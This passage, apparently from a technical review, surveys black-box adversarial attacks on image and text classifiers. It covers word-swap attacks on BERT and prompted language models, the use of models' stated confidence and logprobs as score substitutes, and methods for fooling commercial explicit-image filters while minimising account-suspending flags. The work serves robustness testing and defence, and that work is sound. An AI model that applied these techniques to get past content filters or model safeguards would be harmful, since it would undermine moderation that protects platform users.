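3. For each word still changed, look for a synonym closer in meaning that keeps the label wrong. Then start again from the original text and add the new replacements one at a time until the label changes.

The attacker computes the similarity scores without querying the target, but has to query it to check each restoration. With 20 changed words, step 2 can take up to 210 queries.

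Liu and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, using up to 1,000 queries per text. Accuracy fell to between 0.1 and 2.8 percent on five datasets. The older attacks in the comparison lowered accuracy just as much, because all the attacks shared step 1 and could change any number of words. They differed in how much of the text they left intact.

The next table shows what each step contributes when the target is a small network called WordCNN. MR contains short film reviews, IMDB contains long ones, and AG News contains news items on four topics.

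| Words changed | After step 1 | Without step 2 | Without step 3 | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 39.2% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| AG News | 43.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| IMDB | 31.0% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Restoring words matters most in long texts, where random replacement changes many words that had no effect on the label.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the text services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 film reviews of at least 20 words, with 350 queries per review. The attack changed 7.1 percent of the words on Google's service and 6.2 percent on Alibaba's. The published comparison includes only the size of the changes, not the success rates.

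### Fewer queries, and a check on meaning

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random start but selects later queries more carefully. The attack swaps one changed word at random, then estimates whether the new text is worth a query. The estimate combines similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have already produced a wrong label.

The table compares LBA with HQA-Attack and with TextFooler, an older attack that uses scores. The target is BERT. LBA and HQA-Attack have the same success rate because they use the same random start.

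| Dataset and budget | Success, LBA and HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Success, TextFooler | Words changed, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 90.7% | 14.0% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MR, 150 queries | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 87.3% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 93.3% | 3.7% | 10.1% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

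The size of LBA's lead over HQA-Attack is uncertain. Liu and colleagues reported that HQA-Attack changed 3.6 percent of the words in IMDB reviews with the same query budget and a BERT classifier, about a third of the figure Guo and colleagues reported. Guo and colleagues count the queries used to create the starting text toward the budget, which may explain part of the difference.

The results also don't show that attackers do better without scores, since an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run LBA. TextFooler uses many of its early queries to rank the words by importance and, unlike the label-only attacks, rejects texts that drift too far from the original meaning.

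Some of the successes may not be adversarial examples, because the new words may have changed the text's meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered reviews from each dataset. The volunteers agreed with the original label 90.6 percent of the time on IMDB (700 queries), but only 70.4 percent of the time on MR (100 queries). In many of the cases where they disagreed, the classifier's new label may have been a fair reading of the new text. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed on unaltered reviews, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to the attack. Testers should have people label both the original and altered versions.

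LBA also worked against general language models that classify text when prompted. With 50 queries per MR review, it succeeded on 89.6 percent of reviews against LLaMA 2 and 71.7 percent against a model the paper calls GPT-4o. Against the second model, it had to change about a fifth of the words, which a reader would probably notice.

### Success under a stricter limit

The newest attack, from August 2026, runs three older ones in turn. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, noticed that different attacks succeed on different texts, so they searched for a combination of attacks that succeed where the others fail. They chose HQA-Attack, followed by VIWHard and TextHacker. Each starts again from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries.

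An attack counted as a success only if it changed at most 10 percent of the words and the similarity score was at least 0.9. The table gives success rates for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and for the language model Qwen2.5, with and without extra training on the task. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, Yahoo contains questions on ten topics, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses.

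| Target | Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | HQA-Attack | 43.8% | 32.5% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| DistilBERT | OASIS | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | HQA-Attack | 37.5% | 40.4% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | OASIS | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | HQA-Attack | 18.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 16.1% |
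| Qwen2.5, prompt only | LimeAttack | 47.2% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | OASIS | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |

The limit on changes affects these results more than the choice of attack does. HQA-Attack fools almost any BERT classifier when it can change any number of words, but under this limit it fails on most AG News items. Texts of fewer than ten words are automatically safe, since changing even one word exceeds the 10 percent limit. Chen and colleagues list the average length of SST-2 texts as eight words, so the limit may explain many of the failed attacks on that dataset.

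On the prompted version of Qwen2.5, HQA-Attack did badly, and a tester who ran only that attack would have underestimated the risk by more than half. LimeAttack, which uses a simple local model to estimate which words matter, came close to the full combination.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered one and looks for the few words that keep the label from changing. It hides other words at random, queries the classifier with the results, and counts how often the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" and "character" was enough to preserve the label most of the time, so the attack replaces those words first. The share of queries that leave the label unchanged serves as a crude score, like the averages over noisy copies that Ilyas and colleagues used for images.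 Liang and colleagues report that PivotAttack outperforms seven earlier attacks with a budget of 100 queries.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A language model can describe its confidence in words even if its interface hides the probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses these descriptions as a substitute for the missing scores.

The attacker first prompts the model for several guesses at the label, usually 20. In a second prompt, the attacker asks it to rate each guess from "lowest" to "highest", then converts the ratings to numbers from 1 to 5. Each class's score is the sum of its numbers divided by the total for all classes. For example, four guesses of "positive" rated 4 each and two guesses of "negative" rated 2 each give "positive" a score of 16/20, or 80 percent, leaving aside small starting values. The attacker then tries synonyms for up to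 five words and keeps those that lower the current label's score.

In one example, Llama 3 classified a film review as positive when it contained the phrase "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The label changed to negative when the phrase became "a blithely serious heed at young women".

Formento and colleagues tested 500 texts per task on two small models. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. SSPAttack and TextHoaxer use only labels.

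| Model and task | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 9.7% | 8.4% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 26.7% | 19.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 29.7% | 24.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 14.1% | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 20.0% | 26.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 31.0% | 26.2% | 39.3% |

Successful attacks that used the models' stated confidence took an average of 11 to 43 queries, compared with 20 to 159 for SSPAttack. Each query appears to cover both prompts, so an attacker might have to send twice as many requests. The StrategyQA results are weaker evidence about the attack than the others, because both models answered only about 60 percent of the original questions correctly, and a model that is close to guessing is easy to push into a wrong answer.

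On GPT-4o, the success rates were 14.6 percent for SST-2, 9.2 percent for AG News and 29.7 percent for StrategyQA, compared with 5.3, 1.1 and 20.0 percent for SSPAttack. Trying more words and synonyms raised them to 28.4, 14.8 and 36.8 percent, but successful attacks on AG News then took 412 queries on average.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of stated confidence, because the new attack also searches differently. It starts from the original text, while the two label-only attacks start from a heavily altered one. A fairer control would use the same search but accept word changes at random. There is some indirect evidence that the confidence helps. When Formento and colleagues replaced the rated guesses (6 per text for StrategyQA and 20 for SST-2) with a single number between 0 and 1, the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 45.7 to 25.9 percent on StrategyQA and from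 19.7 to 16.7 percent on SST-2.

The attack also requires a service that displays the model's stated confidence or lets the customer write part of the prompt. A provider can block it by fixing the prompt and returning only one word from a list of labels, but this does not block label-only attacks.

### How well stated confidence tracks the hidden score

Formento and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy and found average gaps of 5 to 15 percentage points on the two small models. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether stated confidence follows the model's hidden probabilities, using 30 open models and eight classification tasks. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the probability it gave its answer. The average correlation across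 individual examples was only 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the correlation was also weak or negative in most cases on Llama-3-8B, a version of one model that Formento and colleagues attacked.

One reason is that models use very few confidence values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different values on each of four datasets, while calculating the confidence from the probabilities of the digits gave at least 630 different values. For an attacker, a stated confidence value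 is therefore much like a score rounded to one decimal place, and most word changes will not change it.

The attack can work despite the low correlation because Zhang and colleagues measured that correlation across different texts, while an attacker compares versions of the same text and needs to know only whether a change lowered the score. Asking for 20 rated guesses also gives a finer-grained score than asking for one number. A tester with an open model can measure how useful the stated confidence is to an attacker by changing one word at a time and counting how often the stated confidence and the hidden probability move in the same direction.

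If a language model samples its answers according to its probabilities, an attacker can estimate those probabilities without asking about confidence, by repeating the same request and counting the labels. With a true probability of 80 percent, 20 requests give an estimate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, and 1,600 requests reduce it to 1 point. Formento and colleagues considered 20 requests per word change impractical. A provider can prevent this attack by making the model always return its most likely label.

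Randomness can also inflate a test result. When Formento and colleagues let the models choose their words more randomly, the success rate on AG News with Mistral rose from 38 to 78 percent. Some labels may have changed by chance, so a tester should send each successful text several times.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a prompt asks a model to answer "positive" or "negative", the probabilities of those two tokens are the class scores that a label-only service would hide. Interfaces usually return these probabilities as logarithms, called "logprobs".

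OpenAI's interface returns up to 20 alternatives for each token, according to the documentation of its Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. The limit was five when the company published *Using logprobs* (2023). A top-20 output could reveal every score in a classifier with ten classes if each label starts with a different token.

Availability depends on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the official reference page, warns that support for settings varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It leaves the details to other pages, and users' reports fill in some of them:

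| Model | Token probabilities, according to users |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Available |
| GPT-5 mini | Not available |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Available with reasoning switched off, but missing when the answer must follow a fixed format |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, though one user reported that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | Not available |

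The first two rows come from *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One person replied there that no OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview has offered log probabilities. The third row comes from *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post by a developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels. Classification often uses fixed output formats, so a provider could lose the probabilities by turning on such a format.

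Google announced in July 2025 that its Vertex AI platform could return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The Gemini rows are based on two threads in Google's forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt found that the two newer models returned no probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests to the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews had been working and then began to produce an error. A tester should therefore send a request to the exact model and settings in use, and repeat it after every update.

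A provider who builds a classifier on one of these models can hide the probabilities from customers. But an attacker who learns which model and prompt the provider uses can query the model directly. The attacker then has a nearly perfect substitute for the classifier, with scores if the model's interface returns them.

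## Measuring what hiding scores costs the attacker

Attackers have working methods for every output format covered so far, so hiding scores helps a provider only by increasing the number of queries needed per adversarial example. Measuring that increase means attacking the same classifier with and without the scores and comparing the query counts. Published figures rarely allow this comparison, because papers on score-based and label-only attacks tend to use different networks, limits and query budgets.

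### A fair comparison

A tester can avoid most of the problems below with this procedure:

1. Fix the exact model weights, the pictures, the goal and the perturbation limit, and use only pictures that the model classifies correctly. For targeted attacks, also fix each picture's target class and the number of target photos the attacker has, as *GuidedRay* does.
2. For each output format, run the strongest attacks that need only that format.
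3. Run white-box attacks on the same pictures. The accuracy that remains is the floor, the lowest that an attacker with only queries should be able to reach.
4. Let each attack run up to the largest budget, and record the query at which it first succeeds on each picture. Success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries can then all come from one run.
5. Count every label-only success as a success against the more revealing formats too, since an attacker who receives scores can ignore them.

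If attacks with scores reach an 80 percent success rate after 200 queries and label-only attacks reach it after 700, hiding the scores has multiplied the queries needed for that success rate by 3.5. The ratio may be quite different at 50 or 95 percent, so one ratio isn't enough to measure the defence's effect.

Testing two attacks on the same pictures also makes small differences between them easier to detect. If the attacks each succeed on about half of 1,000 pictures, drawn separately for each attack, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The margin falls to about 1.6 points if both attacks are tested on the same 1,000 pictures and their results differ on 69 of them.

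In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) put 29 query attacks into one codebase and ran them on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class. They repeated some tests on five random sets of this kind, and the results hardly changed. Some pictures resisted every attack or needed far more queries than the rest, apparently because they lay far from the decision boundary. Two papers that use a few hundred pictures each can therefore report different results because one set contains more of these hard pictures.

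The best attacks in the benchmark, CISA with labels and MCG with scores, both used a substitute model. Among the random searches, which need no substitute, RayS did best with labels and the Square attack with scores. The benchmark only covers attacks up to 2023, so a tester should add newer ones such as DPAttack.

Even this benchmark doesn't directly measure how much hiding scores hinders an attacker, because Zheng and colleagues chart label-only attacks by the size of the change after a given number of queries and score-based attacks by their success rate. To compare them, a tester can count a label-only attack as successful once its change falls below the limit.

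### Five robust networks, with and without scores

In one of the few direct comparisons, Chen and Gu attacked five CIFAR-10 networks, each trained for robustness with a different method. They used 1,000 pictures, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries. The table gives the share of pictures that each network still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. PGD and CW are white-box attacks with 100 steps each.

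| Training method | No attack | PGD (weights) | SignHunter (scores) | CW (weights) | Square (scores) | RayS (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| SENSE | 91.9% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
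| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the network with standard adversarial training, the best attack with scores reduced accuracy to 50.9 percent, and the label-only attack reduced it to 54.0 percent. The attacks succeeded on about 42 percent and 38 percent, respectively, of the pictures the network originally got right. The best white-box attack did almost exactly as well as the best attack with scores. Hiding this network's scores protected very few pictures from an attacker with enough queries.

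The result depends heavily on which label-only attack the tester picks. HopSkipJump left the same network with 76.8 percent accuracy, and Sign-OPT left it with 85.1 percent. A tester who ran only HopSkipJump would have concluded that hiding the scores protected 26 points of accuracy instead of 3.

These success rates, measured at the end of a long attack, don't show how many extra queries the label-only attacker needed. RayS's results levelled off after about 10,000 queries. In a test by Liu and colleagues on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RayS had succeeded on only 20.5 percent of pictures after 1,000 queries, and DPAttack on about 22 percent. Hiding scores could matter more when the attacker has only 1,000 queries, but neither paper reports how a score-based attack does with that number.

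### Why labels did better than scores on three networks

On the last three networks in the table, RayS beat every attack that used scores or weights, by 10 points or more. Extra information can't make an attacker weaker, so those attacks must have used it badly.

In the table's results, the choice of loss function (the quantity an attack tries to raise or lower) mattered far more than access to the weights. CW and Square both use the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. On the three networks, their results were never more than half a point apart, although CW uses the weights and Square uses only scores. PGD and SignHunter both use cross-entropy, which depends only on the score of the correct class, and their results were within about 3 points of each other.

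Cross-entropy can be a poor guide for an attack because it ignores how the other classes' scores are distributed. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.50 in two altered pictures. Cross-entropy is the same for both, even if one picture's label is about to change because another class has 0.45, while in the other picture nine other classes share the remainder, with about 0.06 each.

The gap differs between these two pictures, but it can still be a poor guide to distance. A picture with a gap of 1 that closes at a rate of 10 per unit of change is 0.1 from the boundary. Another with a gap of 0.5 that closes at a rate of 1 is 0.5 away, yet an attack guided by the gap will select this second picture. RayS avoids this error because it measures the distance to the boundary directly. Chen and Gu offer this as a partial explanation and conclude that the three networks are no more robust than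 the first two. A training method that flattened the scores around each picture would produce the same pattern, which would make this a case of gradient masking.

The SENSE network's accuracy under attack is at most 42.5 percent whatever the interface returns, because an attacker with scores or weights can also run RayS. The white-box accuracy of 57.9 percent therefore overstates its robustness. Subtracting one column from another would suggest that publishing the scores makes this network 16 points safer. Step 5 of the procedure prevents that error. A label-only result below the white-box one shows that the tester needs a better white-box attack.

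Chen and Gu also report the average distance to the boundary that each label-only attack found over all the test pictures. RayS's averages were 0.038 and 0.040 on the first two networks and 0.029 to 0.031 on the other three. The average includes pictures whose distance is above the limit, so it can reflect progress that the success rate doesn't count. It is an upper bound on the true average distance, since a better attack might find a closer point.

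### Charging for failed attacks

The median query counts in most papers leave out failed attacks, which flattered HopSkipJump in the ResNet-50 test by Chen and Gu. A fairer figure also charges for the failures. If an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of pictures, uses $\bar q$ queries on average when it succeeds, and gives up after $Q$ queries, the cost per success is

$$\bar q+\frac{1-s}{s}\,Q$$

Applying this to the same ImageNet test, with its limit of 10,000 queries, gives the last column below.

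| Attack | Success rate | Median, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 655.5 | 61,800 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 183 | 41,000 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 20,900 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 594 |

HopSkipJump falls from first place to third. At least in this test, it is actually about 70 times worse than RayS, although its median made it look slightly better.

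Zheng and colleagues divide the average query count by the success rate. This accounts for failed attacks, but treats each one as using only as many queries as a successful attack. For HopSkipJump, it would give about 3,800 queries instead of 41,000.

The formula applies to an attacker who can move on to another picture after a failure, such as a spammer with thousands of images. This attacker should often give up early. In the DPAttack results that Liu and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, each success takes an average of about 64 queries with a limit of 50 queries per picture, and 180 with a limit of 3,000. The success rate at a high limit matters more to an attacker who has to get one particular picture past the filter.

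### HopSkipJump's conflicting results

HopSkipJump's 19.9 percent success rate also fits badly with the results in the attack's own paper. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ change of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so at least half of their images were well within a limit of 0.05 by 5,000 queries. Chen and Gu used the same type of network and twice as many queries, but the attack succeeded within that limit on only about a fifth of the images.

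An independent test comes closer to the original result. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 with 500 ImageNet pictures. The attack needed a median of 3,591 queries to reach a median ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or 0.031. Interpolating between the original figures gives roughly 2,200 queries for the same change, so the attack was slower in this test but still worked on at least half the pictures.

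Liu and colleagues' results support the low figure. HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5 percent of their pictures after 500 queries and 21.0 percent after 5,000, at a limit of 0.05. The attack had effectively stalled, whereas in the original test the median change shrank by more than two-thirds between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Something in the set-up probably stopped it, but neither of the papers with low figures identifies the cause. The problem seems specific to ImageNet, since Chen and Gu found that HopSkipJump succeeded 99.7 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, roughly as expected from the the attack's original paper.

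A tester planning to use HopSkipJump should first run it on an ordinary ResNet-50 and check that the median ℓ∞ change falls to about 0.03 within 4,000 queries. RayS passes a similar check. It needed 328 queries to reach 8/255 in the independent test, close to the median of 296 its own paper reports for the looser limit of 0.05. RayS was thus about 11 times as fast as a working HopSkipJump, still a large advantage but much less than a factor of 70.

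In Liu and colleagues' figures, HopSkipJump's success rate falls from 23.0 percent at 3,000 queries to 21.0 percent at 5,000. That can't happen within a single run, because a picture the attack has broken stays broken. Each query budget must have had its own run, with fresh random choices, so differences of a few points between budgets mean little.

### Money and time

An attack's cost is the number of queries times the price per query, and the shortest time it can take is the number of queries divided by the rate limit. The table uses the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for Clarifai, and the limit of 1,800 requests a minute that Chen and colleagues reported for Google's image service. Prices and limits change, so one column gives the cost at $1 per 1,000 queries, which readers can multiply by a provider's current price per 1,000.

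| Attack | Output | Queries | At $1 per 1,000 | At $2.40 per 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, untargeted, on Google's service | Labels | 19 | $0.02 | $0.05 | 1 second |
| RayS, untargeted, ResNet-50 | Labels | 594 | $0.59 | $1.43 | 20 seconds |
| NES, targeted | All scores | 11,550 | $12 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, targeted (extrapolated) | Labels | 50,000 | $50 | $120 | 28 minutes |
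| NES, targeted | Labels | 2.7 million | $2,700 | $6,480 | 25 hours |

All the rows use an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The two NES rows show medians over successful attacks. The figure of 50,000 queries for HopSkipJump extends the trend in its targeted results.

Price is no longer an obstacle to untargeted attacks. Even at $100 per 1,000 queries, the 19 queries that DPAttack averaged on Google's service would cost less than $2. Rising prices would drive away customers long before they deterred attackers.

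Targeted attacks cost more, and the label-only figure in the 2018 comparison of $28 with $6,480 is out of date. If the HopSkipJump extrapolation is right, the gap has shrunk from a factor of over 200 to about 4. But this compares a newer label-only attack with the 2018 score-based one, and newer score-based attacks are cheaper too. No one will know the current ratio for targeted attacks until someone runs the best attack of each kind on the same pictures.

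These times hold only if the attacker can use the whole rate limit. HopSkipJump can, because it sends queries in batches, but each RayS query depends on the answer to the previous one. If the service takes a quarter of a second to reply, 594 RayS queries take two and a half minutes instead of 20 seconds. An attacker can work on many pictures at once, though, so slow replies delay the first success more than they reduce the total number of successes.

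For attacks that train a substitute model, testers should also state how many adversarial examples they assume the attacker wants. If training takes 6,400 queries, it accounts for most of the queries needed to produce a single example, but adds only 6.4 queries per example when the attacker produces a thousand.

### Queries that get the attacker into trouble

On a site that filters uploads, the attacker may pay nothing per query but lose an account after too many banned pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separate flagged queries, which the classifier itself labels as bad, from all the others. They write the attacker's cost as

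$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. Only the classifier's answer counts. A harmless photo that the filter wrongly rejects is a flagged query, and a successful adversarial example is not.

Ordinary label-only attacks trigger many flags because they work along the boundary between "bad" and "allowed", and about half of their queries land on the "bad" side. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with the original class standing in for "bad", 50 to 54 percent of queries were flagged for HopSkipJump, OPT and Sign-OPT, 74 percent for RayS and 84 percent for the Boundary Attack.

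The researchers reduced the number of flags by changing how an attack measures the distance to the boundary. With 10,000 possible steps between an allowed picture and the banned original, repeated halving finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which about 7 are flagged. The attacker can instead start at the allowed picture and move one step at a time towards the original until the first flag, which marks the boundary. This triggers only one flag but can take up to 10,000 queries. A compromise is to move 100 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back 100 steps and continue in single steps. This takes at most about 200 queries and triggers two flags.

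RayS can sometimes avoid even the single flag. It only has to establish that a new direction is better than the old one, so the search can stop once the distance has dropped to 90 percent of its previous best.

The next table shows what the attacker gives up in exchange. It combines the paper's query counts with the reductions the paper reports, for ImageNet images and a median change of 8/255 in ℓ∞ for RayS or 10 in ℓ2 for the other attacks.

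| Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, single steps | 103 | 287 |
| RayS, strides then steps | 138 | 77 |
| OPT, original | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT, single steps | 686 | 1.7 million |
| OPT, strides then steps | 1,216 | 22,000 |
| HopSkipJump, original | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump, single steps | 611 | 1.1 million |

The new search adds few or no queries to RayS. The version with strides needs fewer queries of both kinds than the original because it stops early. The single-step version avoids 141 flags but makes about 60 more queries in total, so it helps the attacker even if a flag matters less to them than an ordinary query.

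HopSkipJump gains much less. It spends 93 percent of its ℓ2 queries on single probes near the boundary, and half of those will be flagged whatever search method it uses. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the probes with distance measurements like OPT's, each of which takes thousands of allowed queries. This avoids about 340 flags but adds 1.1 million queries, so it makes sense only if avoiding one flag is worth over 3,300 ordinary queries to the attacker.

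Flagged queries fall by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 across all the attacks. The drop is largest for OPT, which originally triggered the most flags. After the change, OPT triggers about 1.4 times fewer flags than the original HopSkipJump.

### A commercial filter for explicit images

The same paper tests RayS on a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 pictures. The detector rates each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. To reach a median change of 32/255, the original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The single-step version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. (The paper puts the increase in total queries at 1.21 times, but these counts give 1.38.)

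The increase was small partly because the service accepts ordinary image files. Their brightness levels are 1/255 apart, so a walk can take at most 255 steps. This spacing also makes the attack less precise, which may be why it needed a change four times as large as on ImageNet. A change of 32 levels is easy to see, although the pictures remained recognisably explicit.

Debenedetti and colleagues convert flags into accounts using Meta's published policy, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. At seven flags per account, the original attack needs 25 accounts and the new one needs 12. They estimate that an account can make at least 1,000, and perhaps 10,000, allowed queries for every flagged one, since Facebook lets people upload 1,000 photos to an album and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. These are guesses based on public rules, because platforms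 don't publish how their filters respond to repeated near-misses.

### Attacks for any price ratio

Counting only flagged queries is as one-sided as counting only the total. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of an attack that makes 100 flagged queries and a million others. With ten flags allowed per account, the flags use up 10 accounts. With 2,400 posts allowed per day, the other queries use up about 400, if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches its daily limit. (A patient attacker could reuse the same 10 accounts every day, but would need six weeks.)

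Their framework gives an allowed query a weight of 1 and a flagged query a weight of $c$, and adapts the attack to any value of $c$. The search for the boundary places each query $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the allowed end of the interval to the flagged end. With $c=9$ and 1,000 steps left, the first query goes 100 steps from the allowed end, so it has a 10 percent chance of being flagged. When $c$ is 1, the method is ordinary halving, and as $c$ grows it approaches the single-step walk.

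At $c=1{,}000$, Salmani and colleagues found that halving costs about 2.5 times as much as their search. A slightly bolder split would cost even less, although they describe theirs as having the lowest expected cost. A query yields the most information per unit of cost when its chance $p$ of being flagged satisfies $p=(1-p)^c$. For $c=1{,}000$, $p$ is about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under their rule, and using the higher value would reduce the cost of a long search by roughly another quarter.

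They also change how HopSkipJump estimates directions. The attacker deliberately moves the centre of the probes into the allowed region, so that fewer probes cross the boundary. This shift is new. The estimate also gives the rare flagged answers more weight, as HopSkipJump's baseline already does.

For a flat boundary, one can calculate how many probes an estimate shifted off the boundary needs to be as accurate as one made with 100 probes on it. The shift is measured in units of the typical distance a probe moves towards or away from the boundary.

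| Shift | Share flagged | Probes needed | Flagged probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 16% | 145 | 23 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 486 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4,370 | 6 |

The first unit of shift more than halves the number of flags but requires 45 percent more probes. The third prevents only five more flags and requires nearly 3,900 more probes. If a flagged query is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an allowed one, the best shift is about 2.7, and the weighted query total for the estimate is about 5.5 times lower than on the boundary. Replacing the probes with distance measurements, as in the 2023 attack, is a much less efficient way to avoid flags.

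Salmani and colleagues tested the two changes together on HopSkipJump and on CGBA, the attack that searches along a semicircle. The table shows the median ℓ2 changes for one of their ImageNet networks, with a fixed total cost in each row.

| Price of a flagged query | Total cost allowed | HopSkipJump | With both changes | CGBA | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
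| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

The adaptations hardly matter when a flagged query counts as 2 or 5 others, but they help a lot when it counts as 100 or 1,000. In three of the four rows, though, plain CGBA beats the adapted HopSkipJump, so using a better attack can help more than adapting a weaker one. In the last row, the budget allows fewer than 250 flagged queries. The paper's best result for that network, query weighting and budget is still a change of 5.73, from CGBA with only the new direction estimate.

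The adapted attacks also beat the 2023 version of HopSkipJump at price ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and when only flagged queries counted. All these tests used the ℓ2 norm. The paper doesn't compare its attacks with the modified RayS, which is still the natural choice for an ℓ∞ limit.

### When scores are little help against a filter

Score-based attacks usually start at the original picture and stay on the "bad" side of the boundary until they succeed. As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, nearly every query is therefore flagged. A score-based attack that needs 150 queries triggers about 149 flags, while the single-step RayS took 390 queries but triggered only 103. If a filter suspends accounts for flagged queries, hiding the scores may therefore hinder an attacker less than a comparison of total queries suggests, and in some cases not at all.

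A short attack is the simplest way to avoid flags. Nobody has published flag counts for DPAttack, but an attack that takes 19 queries can trigger at most 19 flags, or three accounts' worth at seven flags each. The 19-query figure comes from Google's image-labelling service, and a filter for explicit images may be harder to fool. A picture prepared on a ready-made substitute triggers at most one flag, and only if it fails. Training a substitute on the target's own answers triggers more flags, because the attacker has to send the target banned pictures as well as allowed ones.

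A tester should report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. Neither count accounts for detectors that compare a user's successive queries. Those detectors have plenty to compare, because decision-based attacks can send tens of thousands of highly similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

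## Adding noise or refusals near the decision boundary

In label-only attacks, most of the useful queries are close to the decision boundary, while ordinary customers mostly send pictures that the classifier recognises with confidence. A provider could therefore give unreliable answers near the boundary, or refuse to answer, and hope that few customers would notice.

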